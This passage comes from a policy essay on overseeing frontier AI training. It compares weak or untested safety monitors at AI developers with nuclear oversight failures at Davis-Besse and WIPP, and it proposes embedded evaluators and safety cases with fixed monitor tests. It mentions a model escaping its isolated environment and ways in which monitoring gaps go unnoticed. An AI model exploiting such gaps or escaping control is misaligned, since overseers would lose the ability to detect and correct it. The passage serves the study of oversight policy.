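Outside evaluators who work inside the company would have the best chance of noticing a weak monitor early. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Someone who is there every week can see which runs have no monitor and how long alarms go unanswered. METR's investigators learned during their visits to OpenAI that their data were incomplete, which they might have missed from a written summary. But being on site is not enough, as the NRC's resident inspector at Davis-Besse missed the opportunity to ask about the rust. Evaluators also need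 access to budgets and logs, the right to publish what they find, and income that does not depend on the company they are evaluating.

In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed that developers be required to present a safety case before continuing a training run for a frontier model, one of the most advanced. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It would reveal an underfunded monitor only if the argument depended on that monitor. If a developer argued instead that the model cannot escape its isolated environment, reviewers who accepted this would have little reason to ask about monitoring. WIPP's safety case similarly relied on roof inspections, and its air monitors ended up in the lowest rank.

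If the safety case does rely on a monitor, the safety case works like a reactor's technical specifications, and a failed test could stop a very expensive training run. Staff would then have the same reason to avoid testing that the technicians at WIPP had. The requirement would need fixed test dates, examples of bad behaviour that the monitor's builders had not seen, and a tester whose own work does not stop when the monitor fails.
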